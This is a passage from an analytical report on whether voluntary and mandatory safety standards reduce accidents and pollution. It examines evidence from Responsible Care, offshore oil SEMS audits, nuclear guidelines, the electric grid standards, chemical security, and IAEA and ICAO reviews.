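Any benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. The programme may have mainly helped firms that joined while Bhopal was still on their minds, or other firms may have caught up. OSHA's 1992 process safety rule applied to both members and non-members, which would have narrowed the gap between them. The study method may also partly explain the original finding.

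### Why accidents might fall while pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the two results by what each improvement is worth to the firm. An accident stops production, injures the firm's own workers and raises its insurance costs. Many precautions against accidents are cheap because they mostly require attention from managers. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign an annual safety report and answer to other chief executives at regional meetings, which may have been enough to get that attention. Cutting toxic emissions often means rebuilding part of a plant. The law did not limit some of the pollutants in the inventory, so a firm that cut them might save nothing.

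A programme without penalties cannot make the $5 million precaution in the ten-firm example worthwhile for a firm. But if managers busy with production have overlooked a $1 million precaution that would save their firm $3 million, a reminder from the programme could be enough to make them take it. Accident prevention probably offers more of these overlooked savings than pollution control does.

This explanation fits the findings, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them. The two studies also used different instruments, and either could be wrong. Differences in honesty or care would distort the pollution figures more than the death figures, because plants report their own pollution and a death at work is hard to conceal.

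### Outside certification from 2005

By 2002 the association had accepted that regulation had caught up with its codes and that the programme was losing support. It voted to require every member to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audit and had to renew the certificate every three years. The auditors certified a company's management system, so the new rule still set no limit on accidents or emissions.

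Li and colleagues tested whether accidents then fell faster at members' plants than at other chemical plants. Their 2014 paper covered 1,460 plants. Members' plants had 32 serious accidents in the ten years before 2005 (3.2 a year) and 23 in the six years from 2005 (3.8 a year). Other plants had 5.9 a year before and 6.0 after. After adjusting for past inspections, penalties and lasting differences between plants, Li and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of certification. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, which covered 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms.

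This is weak evidence that certification does nothing, because there were so few accidents. The main estimate in the 2014 paper is compatible with anything from about 0.4 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year to about 0.6 more. Members' plants had about 0.8, so certification could have halved their accidents without the study detecting it. The association also refused to supply membership records for 2002 to 2004, so the researchers assumed that any firm listed in both 2001 and 2005 had remained a member throughout.

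Certification seems to have done more to reduce pollution than accidents. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 conference paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members' emissions fell relative to those of other chemical plants after certification began. They suggest that an auditor adds little where firms already have their own reasons to act, as with accidents, and more where they don't. That would match the earlier contrast between the two outcomes, but the low number of accidents would explain the null result equally well.

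### What the programme did for the industry's reputation

It is odd that companies kept paying for Responsible Care if it did little for pollution and perhaps only a little for safety. Barnett and King offer an explanation. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that each killed or injured someone, and measured how the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations changed over the next five days. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme.

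Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm reduced the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and became negligible after the programme began. Losses shrank mainly when the firm that had the accident was a member, and they shrank as much for non-members as for members. Non-members could therefore free-ride on a programme that members paid for.

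Barnett and King think the programme worked mostly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and helped one another respond quickly after an accident, so each new accident alarmed people less. Share prices are not direct evidence for this explanation, because they reflect what investors expected but not why. The change between periods could also have other causes, such as fading memories of Bhopal, although the researchers tested for that and found no sign of it.

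A programme that calms investors and neighbours without making plants safer may remove the pressure that defenders of self-regulation count on. In the ten-firm example, the nine rivals would have much less reason to police a careless firm if good public relations cut their loss from $3 million to $500,000.

### Certified safety systems and OSHA's partnership programme

Many firms outside the chemical industry adopt a general standard for managing workplace safety. The best known was OHSAS 18001, first published in 1999, which ISO 45001 replaced in 2018. Like Responsible Care after 2005, both standards require a safety management system and let the firm set its own targets. To get and keep a certificate, a firm must pass audits by an outside body.

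Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, used official injury records to compare certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. They found that workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification, and that injuries fell by about a fifth after certification. This fall is roughly twice the effect of a random government inspection in the studies by Levine, Toffel and Johnson. But the certificates were not randomly assigned, so some of the fall may reflect managers who had already decided to improve. The study also covers common injuries rather than major accidents such as explosions.

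OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which date from 1982, have much stricter entry requirements. A government team visits each workplace that applies to check its safety system. To reach the top level, called Star, a workplace must normally have injury rates below its industry's average. In return, OSHA stops routine inspections, though it still responds to accidents and complaints. OSHA has often pointed out that members have about half their industries' average rate of injuries serious enough to disrupt someone's work.

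The programme admits only workplaces that are already safe, so a gap like that would appear even if membership changed nothing. To find out whether the programme makes workplaces safer, researchers would need to compare those that joined with equally safe ones that did not. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that OSHA had not developed measures of the programme's performance. It also found that some workplaces had remained members after fatal accidents in which inspectors found safety violations. The programme may still be useful if it frees inspectors to visit more dangerous workplaces, but the benefit would go to those workplaces rather than to members.

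### Which features go with real effects

The clearest pattern is that firms in voluntary programmes do better when outsiders check on them. Before Responsible Care had outside audits, its members did no better than other firms on pollution, and by some estimates did worse. Their emissions apparently improved after the audits began. Injuries also fell at workplaces with audited safety systems. Li and colleagues cite two American studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an environmental standard that requires independent audits, improved their environmental performance. Similarly, Short and Toffel found that plants were better at keeping their promises to police themselves when the government watched them closely.

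Independent checks seem to matter less where a precaution pays for itself. The early fall in accidents, if it was real, happened when members were assessing their own compliance. Shared advice and a chief executive's signed commitment might be enough to get managers to take cheap precautions they have neglected, while expensive ones might require auditors and penalties. King and Lenox suggest that the penalties should come from "informed outsiders", because a trade association's leaders are reluctant to punish the companies that fund it and the law restricts how they can do so.

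Voluntary programmes face a trade-off in choosing which workplaces to admit. If a programme admits only safe ones, its label is meaningful to customers and regulators, but its members have less left to fix. If it admits everyone, it includes the plants where improvement would save the most lives, but the least safe plants get the label too. Responsible Care admitted poor performers and had no effective way to make them improve or leave. Expelling plants that failed an audit would have kept the label meaningful, but those plants would have gone on making chemicals with even less pressure from their peers.

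These comparisons involve only a few programmes, which differ in many ways besides their audits. Changing one feature within a single programme is more informative. When the American Chemistry Council introduced certification, it gave members three years to obtain their first certificate. Drawing lots to decide which companies went first would have made this change much more informative, because researchers could have compared certified plants with those still waiting, without having to guess why either had joined.

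## What changes when a voluntary standard is made mandatory

Governments sometimes mandate a standard that an industry already follows voluntarily. The wording and the firms stay nearly the same, so researchers can compare an industry with its own past and largely avoid selection effects. The comparison is imperfect because governments usually send inspectors or auditors along with the new law. They also tend to act just after a disaster, as the FAA did with the DC-10, when firms may already be frightened enough to change.

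### Seventeen years of voluntary adoption offshore

In 1990 a National Research Council board criticised the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated oil drilling in US federal waters. According to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which now regulates offshore safety, the board thought the Service's detailed equipment rules had given operators a "compliance mentality". Operators who concentrated on passing inspections were likely to miss hazards that the rules did not mention.

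In July 1991 the Service proposed that every operator run a safety management system. The operators asked to develop a standard themselves and adopt it voluntarily. In May 1993 their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), published Recommended Practice 75, which covers hazard analysis, maintenance, training and accident investigation, among other things. The Service promised not to regulate for two years while it watched how many operators adopted the practice.

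After the two years, the Minerals Management Service put off its decision. In *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program* (1996), its director said that operators were "well on their way" to having systems in place but that the agency needed another year of data. In *New slant on safety* (1996), Crow quoted an official who wanted to deal with the industry "more as a partner than a policeman". The Service expected to decide by mid-1997, but it did not ask for comments on a possible rule until 2006 or propose one until June 2009.

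Operators adopted the standard in the 1990s knowing that the Service might regulate if they didn't. The early surveys therefore show what firms did under the threat of regulation, which may be more than they would have done without that threat.

### What the adoption figures measure

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), as the regulator was briefly called, justified its binding rule partly by pointing to a decline in voluntary adoption. The final rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), states that operators with 98 per cent of offshore production had reported having a management system in 1998, that the number had fallen to about 60 per cent by 2006, and that only 54 per cent of operators had a system as of 2009. These figures may not measure the same thing, so they may not show the voluntary programme collapsing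 as the threat of regulation faded, as they appear to.

Suppose 100 operators work offshore, and ten of them produce 90 per cent of the output. If those ten and 44 of the small operators adopt the standard, it covers 54 per cent of operators but about 95 per cent of output (the big operators' 90 per cent, plus 44/90 of the remaining 10 per cent). Someone who compared 98 per cent of production in one year with 54 per cent of operators in another would conclude that adoption had collapsed, although the share of production covered had fallen by only about three percentage points.

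The 54 per cent figure comes from the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2009). Operators could voluntarily send the regulator an annual form with their accidents and hours worked. From the forms for 1996 to 2006, the regulator found that an average of 70 out of 130 operators had reported having a system. The figure is therefore an average over those years, not a count for 2009. The regulator suspected that the true number was higher, because an operator could have a system and not send the form.

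The same document breaks the operators down by size:

| Operator's activity | Annual production (barrels of oil equivalent) | Operators | With a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 million or more | 13 | 13 |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 million | 41 | 29 |
| Low | Under 1 million | 76 | 28 |

These figures put a rough upper limit on how much oil and gas came from operators without a system. The 12 moderate operators without one produced less than 120 million barrels a year between them, and the 48 low-activity operators less than 48 million. That makes at most 168 million barrels, while the whole industry produced about 910 million in 2007. So operators with a system probably accounted for more than 80 per cent of production. (The limit is rough because the regulator also sorted operators by how much equipment they ran.)

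That is hard to reconcile with the 60 per cent given for 2006. The final rule cites the results page of the 1998 survey for that number, which cannot contain a 2006 result. A possible source is *Summary of Results for Performance Measures 2004-2007*, which gives the share of production from operators who submitted the voluntary form. That share was 79.5 per cent in 2004, 73.5 in 2005, 65.5 in 2006 and 78.4 in 2007. If the 60 per cent is a loose rounding of the 2006 figure, it measures only the share of production from operators who returned a form, in the year when that share was lowest. The two figures are too far apart to prove this, and the regulator may have had another source.

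However, BSEE's *Summary of Results for Performance Measures 1996-2004* shows that the operators who sent in the form ran 88 per cent of major platforms in 1998 and 66 per cent in 2004. Some operators may have abandoned their safety systems, but the decline could also have come from operators who stopped filling in an optional form, or who sold platforms to smaller companies that had never filled it in.

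The breakdown by size is more reliable than the supposed trend, and it fits the ten-firm example. Every large operator had adopted the standard, while fewer than two in five of the smallest had. Cost may partly explain the gap. The regulator estimated that maintaining a system cost a large operator about $1.7 million a year, or at most 17 cents a barrel for an operator producing 10 million barrels. For a low-activity operator, it estimated $80,000 a year, which would be more than $5 a barrel for the smallest producer in its data.

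### The rule of 2010

The 2009 proposal would have required only four parts of Recommended Practice 75: hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment maintenance and "management of change", which means checking whether a new part, procedure or crew creates a new danger. The regulator chose these four after studying 1,443 incidents between 2001 and 2007, in which 41 people died. Only 25 of the incidents were caused by a safety device failing. The regulator's inspectors mostly checked hardware, so they had little chance of preventing the rest.

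Most of the companies and associations that commented wanted the standard to stay voluntary. In a joint letter (OOC and API, 2009), the Offshore Operators Committee and the American Petroleum Institute argued that offshore workers already got hurt less often than workers in mining and construction, and challenged the accident reports the regulator relied on. Others said that a mandatory system would prevent no more accidents than a voluntary one. BOEMRE replied that only a requirement would get every operator to take part.

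That reply is right about adoption but does not answer the objection about accidents. The incident figures do not separate operators with a management system from those without one. If both groups had accidents at the same rate, extending the system to the remaining operators would have done little good, no matter how many accidents bad management caused.

On April 20, 2010, before the regulator had decided, gas from a well BP was drilling exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The regulator issued its final rule in October. The rule incorporated all of Recommended Practice 75 by reference, rather than only four parts of it, added some requirements on records and contractors, and gave operators a year to comply. The regulator could now cite an operator for a breach, fine it if the breach threatened harm, and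 in serious cases take away its right to operate.

BP was then the largest producer in the Gulf of Mexico, so it was presumably one of the 13 high-activity operators that already had a system. If so, making the standard compulsory in 1997 would not have given BP a system it lacked. It might have brought outside auditors to BP's rigs, but even the 2010 rule let operators use their own qualified staff as auditors. A 2013 rule required accredited outside auditors from June 2015.

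### What the auditors found

Offshore operators had until November 15, 2013 to complete the first audits of their safety and environmental management systems (SEMS). Oil & Gas Journal's *BSEE cites 12 offshore operators for not meeting SEMS deadline* reports that 73 did, and that the regulator, BSEE, cited the other 12. Offshore Engineer's *BSEE cites 12 for SEMS non-compliance* adds that BSEE ordered five of the 12 to stop operations the next day for failing to provide an audit plan and a completed audit.

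Nearly every company complied after that, as the regulator's figures for four rounds of audits show:

| Audit cycle | Reports | Share of companies operating at the end | Average faults per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2014 | 87 | 96% | not comparable |
| 2014 to 2017 | 60 | 100% | 9.4 |
| 2017 to 2020 | 52 | 100% | 9.2 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 50 | 100% | 7.8 |

The number of reports fell mainly because companies merged. The change is large even after allowing for that and for some under-reporting before 2010. About half of operators had said on an optional form that they had a system, and within four years of the rule almost all operators had submitted an audit of one. The legal requirement, backed by orders to stop work, clearly increased adoption.

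The early reports contained little about implementation. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OTC*, an official told an industry conference that the reports ranged from a blank spreadsheet to a long narrative. Operators with an existing system had matched it to the new rule, and the rest had mostly written down what they were already doing. BSEE (2014) judged the reports too varied for statistical analysis. Some operators believed that the regulator would hold any fault against them, which gave them a reason to prefer an audit that found none. Under a voluntary standard, an operator risks less by looking for its own faults.

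Later audits were more informative. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations* sorts the faults they found by type. Between the second and third cycles, the share of faults in the system's design fell from 41 to 26 per cent, while the share in how it was carried out rose from 39 to 50 per cent. So more operators had the right procedures, and the main remaining problem was failure to follow them. Auditors found workers ignoring the procedures for isolating machinery during repairs, crews testing equipment at less than the required pressure, and heavily corroded cranes still in use. Calder Chlorine had a similar problem, with a good policy but skipped valve tests.

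After the fourth audit cycle, BSEE (2024) described "stalled progress". Five of the system's 17 elements, including maintenance and safe work practices, accounted for most of the faults. These five also most directly affect whether someone gets hurt. Between the second and fourth cycles, faults per audit in these five rose from 4.7 to 4.9, while faults in the other twelve fell from 4.8 to 2.9.

Even the modest overall improvement is doubtful. The same analysis gives a fourth-cycle average of 9.5 faults for deepwater operators and 11.5 for the rest. The average for all operators should lie between those two figures, but it is given as 7.8, so at least one of the three is wrong or based on a different count. The third-cycle figures are consistent, with averages of 5 for deepwater operators, 11 for the rest and 9.2 for all operators. If the fourth-cycle figures for the two groups are correct,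 average faults rose overall and nearly doubled for deepwater operators.

Operators often fixed the specific faults an auditor found without asking what had caused them. One operator responded to poor accident investigations by emailing the investigators a reminder. In three audits, operators had still not corrected faults found in earlier audits.

The audits also largely missed drilling rigs. Half of the 48 rigs working in early 2023 had never been audited, and auditors had visited only 13 during the fourth cycle. Operators hire rigs for short periods, and argue that a newly hired rig has too few records to audit and that auditing one about to leave is not worth the effort. The regulator doubts that its rules allow it to require these audits. Audits are therefore least common in the kind of operation that led to the rule, since the Deepwater Horizon was a hired rig.

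### Whether accidents fell

On its website, BSEE reports a general reduction in injury and incident rates since 2010, but its fourth-cycle analysis describes the safety measures as levelling off and occasionally getting worse. The 2023 charts in a separate summary (BSEE, 2024) also use 2010 as the base year. Because a disaster occurred that year, the downward trend may partly reflect the choice of starting point.

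Accident counts from the voluntary years show no clear trend to compare with later counts. The industry had between four and nine blowouts a year from 1996 to 2004. Fires and explosions rose from 87 in 1996 to 98 in 2003, then dropped to 62 in 2004. The number of offshore production structures fell from 2,844 at the end of 2012 to 1,622 ten years later, so raw accident counts would probably have fallen even without a new rule.

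In 2010 the government also suspended deepwater drilling for several months and wrote new rules on well design. A report summarised in Oilwoman Magazine's *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico* concluded that the industry manages major risks better than it did before Deepwater Horizon but still lags in places, such as the supervision of contractors, who do more than 80 per cent of the work on rigs. Because several things changed in the same year, this general improvement is not evidence that any particular rule worked.

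No study seems to have isolated the effect of making the standard binding, although comparing two groups of operators would be a reasonable way to try. The rule required much more of the roughly 60 operators without a reported system than of the 70 that had one. If compulsory adoption prevents accidents, accident rates should have fallen further among the 60. The optional forms can't be used for this comparison, because they contain no figures from before the rule for operators that did not submit them, but the regulator's own reports of serious incidents cover every company. There are few operators and many have since merged, so even a careful study might miss a moderate effect.

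### A reactor standard that stayed voluntary

Severe accident management guidelines at American nuclear plants went through a similar debate and stayed voluntary. They are instructions for a reactor accident in which the fuel has begun to melt and the ordinary emergency procedures no longer apply. They help the staff decide, for example, whether to release radioactive gas on purpose to keep the containment building from bursting. In the 1990s the utilities promised the NRC that every plant would have them by the end of 1998, and the NRC did not make them a requirement.

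After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, NRC inspectors checked the voluntary guidelines for managing severe accidents at every American nuclear plant. All the plants had them, and nearly all kept a copy in the technical support centre, where engineers gather in an emergency. Fewer kept copies in the control room or at the off-site emergency centre. About nine plants in ten trained their staff to use the guidelines, but only about six in ten practised them in regular exercises, and about four in ten included them in the periodic reviews that keep plant procedures up to date. Without those reviews, the guidelines might still give the old location of a pump that had since been moved.

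An NRC task force blamed this unevenness on the guidelines' voluntary status. In July 2011 it proposed that the NRC make them mandatory, combine them with the plants' other emergency procedures, and set standards for training and exercises.

The same inspectors had also found problems with a binding requirement. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered plants to keep equipment and plans for coping with large fires and explosions. In the spring of 2011, some plants had equipment that did not work or plans they could not have carried out as written, and the NRC saw signs of a wider failure to maintain such measures. The two sets of precautions differ too much for a fair comparison, but plants evidently neglected mandatory precautions as well as voluntary ones.

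In 2015 the NRC's staff included the severe accident guidelines in a draft rule on accidents more extreme than the plants were designed for. The NRC must usually show that a new requirement for existing plants would increase safety substantially and be worth its cost. The staff calculated that the guidelines would have only a small benefit, because severe accidents are so unlikely, and relied mainly on the argument that plants should have another layer of defence. The commissioners did not think that was enough and took the guidelines out of the rule.

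The arrangement falls between a voluntary standard and a binding one. Each utility promised the NRC in writing to keep its guidelines up to date, and the NRC told its inspectors to check this periodically during routine inspections. The final rule of 2019 left the guidelines out. A written promise is weaker than a licence condition because breaking it is not in itself a violation for which the NRC can fine the plant. The arrangement also depends on the routine inspection programme, which the NRC may soon change.

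Every company adopted the standard in both industries, voluntarily in nuclear power and under a legal requirement offshore. The nuclear industry had fewer companies to persuade, and INPO and a shared insurer to persuade them. Both industries still had trouble using the standard consistently. Reactor operators did not always practise or update their guidelines, and offshore crews did not always follow their procedures. Making a standard binding seems to help most where many firms have not adopted it, as with small oil companies, and less where firms have adopted it but don't use it.

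### Power lines after the 2003 blackout

Electric utilities also ran on voluntary standards for decades. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States, they founded the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968 to write rules for keeping the shared grid stable. Utilities mostly complied while they were regional monopolies that relied on one another for help. When states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, a utility that spent money on reliability was helping its competitors. By 1997 an expert panel convened by NERC wanted the standards made mandatory, but Congress did not act.

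On August 14, 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, so its control room did not realise what was happening. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint inquiry by the two governments found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's voluntary standards, and its main recommendation was to make the standards mandatory. Congress passed a law to do this in 2005, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

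In this case the firm at the centre of the disaster had broken the voluntary standard, whereas BP had apparently adopted its industry's standard. The grid failure is therefore the better example of a disaster that compliance might have prevented. Blackouts have continued under binding standards. A large one in Florida in 2008 led to a $25 million penalty for the utility responsible, and another in 2011 cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico. Large blackouts are too rare to tell whether the law made them less frequent. NERC was also rewriting its standards and auditing utilities more closely in the years before the standards became binding, so even a clear improvement would have had several possible causes.

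### A mandate that lapsed

Congress can also remove a standard's legal force and leave everything else in place, as it did with security at chemical plants. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required plants with chemicals that terrorists might steal or release to carry out an approved security plan. About 3,200 plants were under this requirement by July 2023, when the law behind the programme expired. The House had voted almost unanimously to renew the law, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. Two years later Congress had still not renewed the law.

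The responsible agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could no longer inspect the plants, make them follow their plans, or check employees' names against the government's list of suspected terrorists. It now advises plants that ask for help. The American Chemistry Council had lobbied to keep the law, which makes sense if its members were going to pay for security anyway, because the law made their competitors pay too.

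This lapse should be a good test, since no disaster caused it and the plants were the same the day before and the day after, but the inspections that would have measured its effect ended with the legal duty. While the programme ran, the agency found at least one security gap in more than a third of its inspections, so plants fell short even when they expected inspectors. They probably neglect more now, especially guards, drills and background checks, which cost money every year, whereas a fence stays up once it is built. If Congress revives the programme, inspectors could compare their first findings with those from early 2023 to learn how much security the plants had kept up voluntarily.

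### Disasters change behaviour as well as law

The Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP tens of billions of dollars, which gave oil companies a strong reason to be careful whether or not the law changed. Suppose that 54 of 100 operators have a management system before a disaster, fear persuades another 20 to adopt one, and a new law brings in the remaining 26. Someone comparing adoption before and after would credit the law with all 46. Comparing accidents in the same way would overstate the law's effect even more, because frightened managers also become more careful in ways that no standard covers.

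The American response to Fukushima shows that firms do act before a law requires it. Utilities began buying portable pumps and generators within a year of the accident, before the NRC had ordered them to. But they expected an order, so it is hard to tell whether they acted from fear of another accident or fear of regulation. The same is true of their written promise about severe accident guidelines, which they made while the NRC was deciding whether to impose a rule.

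Proposals for mandatory standards predated both disasters. The offshore regulator published its proposal ten months before the explosion, and NERC's panel called for binding standards six years before the Ohio lines failed. The disasters overcame opposition to these proposals, and the explosion also seems to have made the offshore rule broader. Researchers would have a much better idea of what either law did if a regulator had imposed it at a time without a recent disaster.

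Three and a half years after the April 2010 disaster, 12 of 85 offshore operators had not completed the first compulsory audit, and some complied only after the regulator had cited them or stopped their work. This suggests that fear alone was not enough, since it would have led operators to set up their systems soon after the disaster. Fear should also fade, as it seems to have done after earlier accidents, but every company still operating submitted an audit in the cycle that ended in 2023. That is good evidence that the law, and not just the memory of the disaster, kept operators submitting audits. It is much weaker evidence about what crews did on the platforms, where the regulator thought progress had stalled.

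## Whether non-binding international standards change what states do

Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico submitted their audits partly because the regulator could order them to stop work. International bodies write most of their safety standards for states, which nobody can shut down and usually nobody can fine. Whether a standard is legally binding may therefore affect states differently from companies. A state can break a binding treaty and face only criticism, and it may follow a non-binding standard because other countries would otherwise keep its airlines out.

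### Nuclear standards and the reviews that states invite

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, has published more than 200 safety standards, according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The agency must follow them in its own operations, and states must follow them in any operation the agency assists, according to the IAEA's *Safe use of nuclear technology*. Otherwise, each state decides whether to adopt them. The IAEA explains that a government accepting its help with a reactor project must sign an agreement to apply the standards to that project. However, utilities built most large power plants without such help.

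The standards usually reach those plants through a national regulator, which borrows from them when it writes its own rules. ONR, for example, used them as a benchmark when it reviewed the principles its inspectors use to judge a plant's safety. An operator may then have to satisfy an inspector on a point that originated with the agency, even if no British law cites the agency's standard.

The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* describes the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, as the first legally binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations. The convention requires its members, among other things, to license their plants and keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. These duties are much more general than the IAEA's detailed standards. About every three years, each member reports on its own plants, reads the other members'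 reports and sends them questions, and answers questions about its own report at a meeting in Vienna. The American report of May 2026 is part of this process.

The treaty sets no penalty for a bad report. Like INPO, it relies on embarrassment, but INPO sends its own inspectors, whereas governments report on themselves under the treaty. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes a similar weakness in public health, where states assess their own readiness for epidemics and can manipulate the results.

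If a government invites it, the IAEA sends teams of foreign experts to compare the national regulator with the agency's standards, and other teams to do the same at individual plants. The teams make recommendations, and a follow-up team may return some years later to see what has been done about them. In Pakistan, for example, a team returned at the government's request to check progress since a 2014 review, according to Dawn's *Pakistan's nuclear regulatory body effective, says IAEA mission*.

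States appear to act on most of what these teams recommend. In 2019 a team gave the United Kingdom 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. By the 2024 follow-up, the country had dealt with 19 of the recommendations and ten of the suggestions, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024) adds that the team closed all seven recommendations that concerned ONR. So the team closed 12 of the 17 that concerned only the government or other bodies. The team also found that some regulators could not recruit and keep enough inspectors, and recommended pay reform where necessary. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a regulator can quickly fix what it controls and has more trouble with anything that needs money or legislation.

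Other results look better still. World Nuclear News' *Spain has successfully enhanced regulatory framework, says IAEA* reports that Spain had addressed 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from 2018. The IAEA says that by the follow-up visit, usually 18 months later, operators of individual plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on more than 95 per cent of issues (World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*).

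These figures probably overstate the effect. A government that has ignored its recommendations has little reason to invite the team back, so the follow-ups may cover the more diligent states. "Satisfactory progress" includes unfinished work, and the IAEA is reporting on its own programme. Some states would have made the changes anyway. Still, the British follow-up left five recommendations open, so the teams do not approve everything they see.

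The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards always bind the agency itself, but it did not undergo an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission until 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*.

### How European regulators turned shared levels into national rules

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has no legal power over its members. In 2006 it published safety "reference levels" for existing reactors, covering areas including emergency preparedness and plant modifications. The members promised to write these levels into their national rules.

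The regulators also agreed on how to check compliance. For each reference level, every regulator had to say whether its country had an equivalent national requirement and whether all the country's operating plants had implemented the level (WENRA, 2011). The answers would therefore show if a country had a good rule that its plants ignored, or if its plants took the precaution without being required to.

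WENRA revised the levels after Fukushima, and its 17 members, whose countries had 136 reactors, agreed on the new set in 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*. WENRA set a target of putting them into national rules by 2017. The members did not fully meet it, and WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) describes each country's plan for the levels still outstanding. WENRA has since revised the levels again, and its *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026) continues the annual count of how many are in national rules.

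This promise had an unusual advantage because the people who made it ran the national regulators and could often carry it out themselves. A diplomat who signs a safety declaration has to persuade other officials at home. The levels did not bind states, but once a regulator had written them into its rules, operators had to meet them, and the regulator could inspect operators and penalise those that did not.

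It is harder to say how much safer the plants became as a result. WENRA's *Summary Report on Implementation and Benchmarking* (2023) found that operators had made many of the required improvements long before the European Union's directive on nuclear safety or the Vienna Declaration, a non-binding statement that the Convention's members adopted in 2015. But the reference levels reflected practices that regulators already expected, so some plants may have met them from the start.

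### What aviation audits measure

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, publishes its standards and recommended practices in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. ICAO uses "shall" in standards and "should" in recommended practices. For example, states "shall" set minimum qualifications for their technical staff and "should" pay safety inspectors enough to recruit and keep them.

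A state may lawfully depart from an ICAO standard as long as it notifies ICAO of the difference, so that other countries know about it. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) calls the standards "presumptively binding", which puts them between a voluntary standard and a binding requirement.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well governments oversee aviation, rather than inspecting particular aircraft. The edition of its questionnaire used until recently had 790 questions. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily.

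ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares the scores of 159 states in 2014 and 2024. The average rose from 62.5 to 68.7 per cent. It reached 69 per cent in 2025, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety*. Progress varied a good deal between the parts of the audit:

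| Part of the oversight system | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Authorities and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
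| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores in the top five rows, which cover what a state needs before it can oversee anyone, rose by an average of 9.6 points. Scores in the bottom three, which cover what it does with those powers, rose by 3.7. In western and central Africa, the score for aviation law reached 83 per cent, above the world average, but the score for resolving safety problems was only 36 per cent. The offshore oil companies also improved the design of their management systems more than their use of them.

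In repeat audits, states' scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO considers the net gain of 4.9 points a sign that the programme works. But changes this large in both directions suggest that states often lose what they have gained, or that the scores depend partly on the auditors and the questions.

States can also raise their scores between full audits. Nigeria scored 70.1 per cent in 2023 and 91.5 per cent after a validation visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). On such a visit, ICAO's experts check evidence that the state has corrected faults found earlier. The state gets credit for real corrections, but the experts are less likely than in a new audit to find anything that has got worse. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that in 2025 the programme identified 2,862 faults and closed 985, and that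 seven of its activities were postponed.

### Scores and accidents

States with higher scores for compliance with ICAO standards tend to have fewer deaths on their commercial flights. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) found that these deaths were related to compliance, and that fatality rates also varied with national income and population. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Spence (2013) found that the fatality rate fell as compliance rose, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

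The thesis result makes it less likely that compliance is just a stand-in for wealth, but it does not rule out other explanations. A government that runs its aviation authority well probably also maintains its airports and radar, and may have courts and schools that help airlines in ways auditors don't measure. Such a country could have a high score and few crashes even if the ICAO standards had no effect.

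ICAO has made the same claim with regional figures. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an independent aviation safety group, called the relationship between accident rates and weak oversight "extraordinarily strong". But there are only a few regions, and they differ in many ways besides oversight, so a strong correlation between regional averages is weaker evidence than it sounds.

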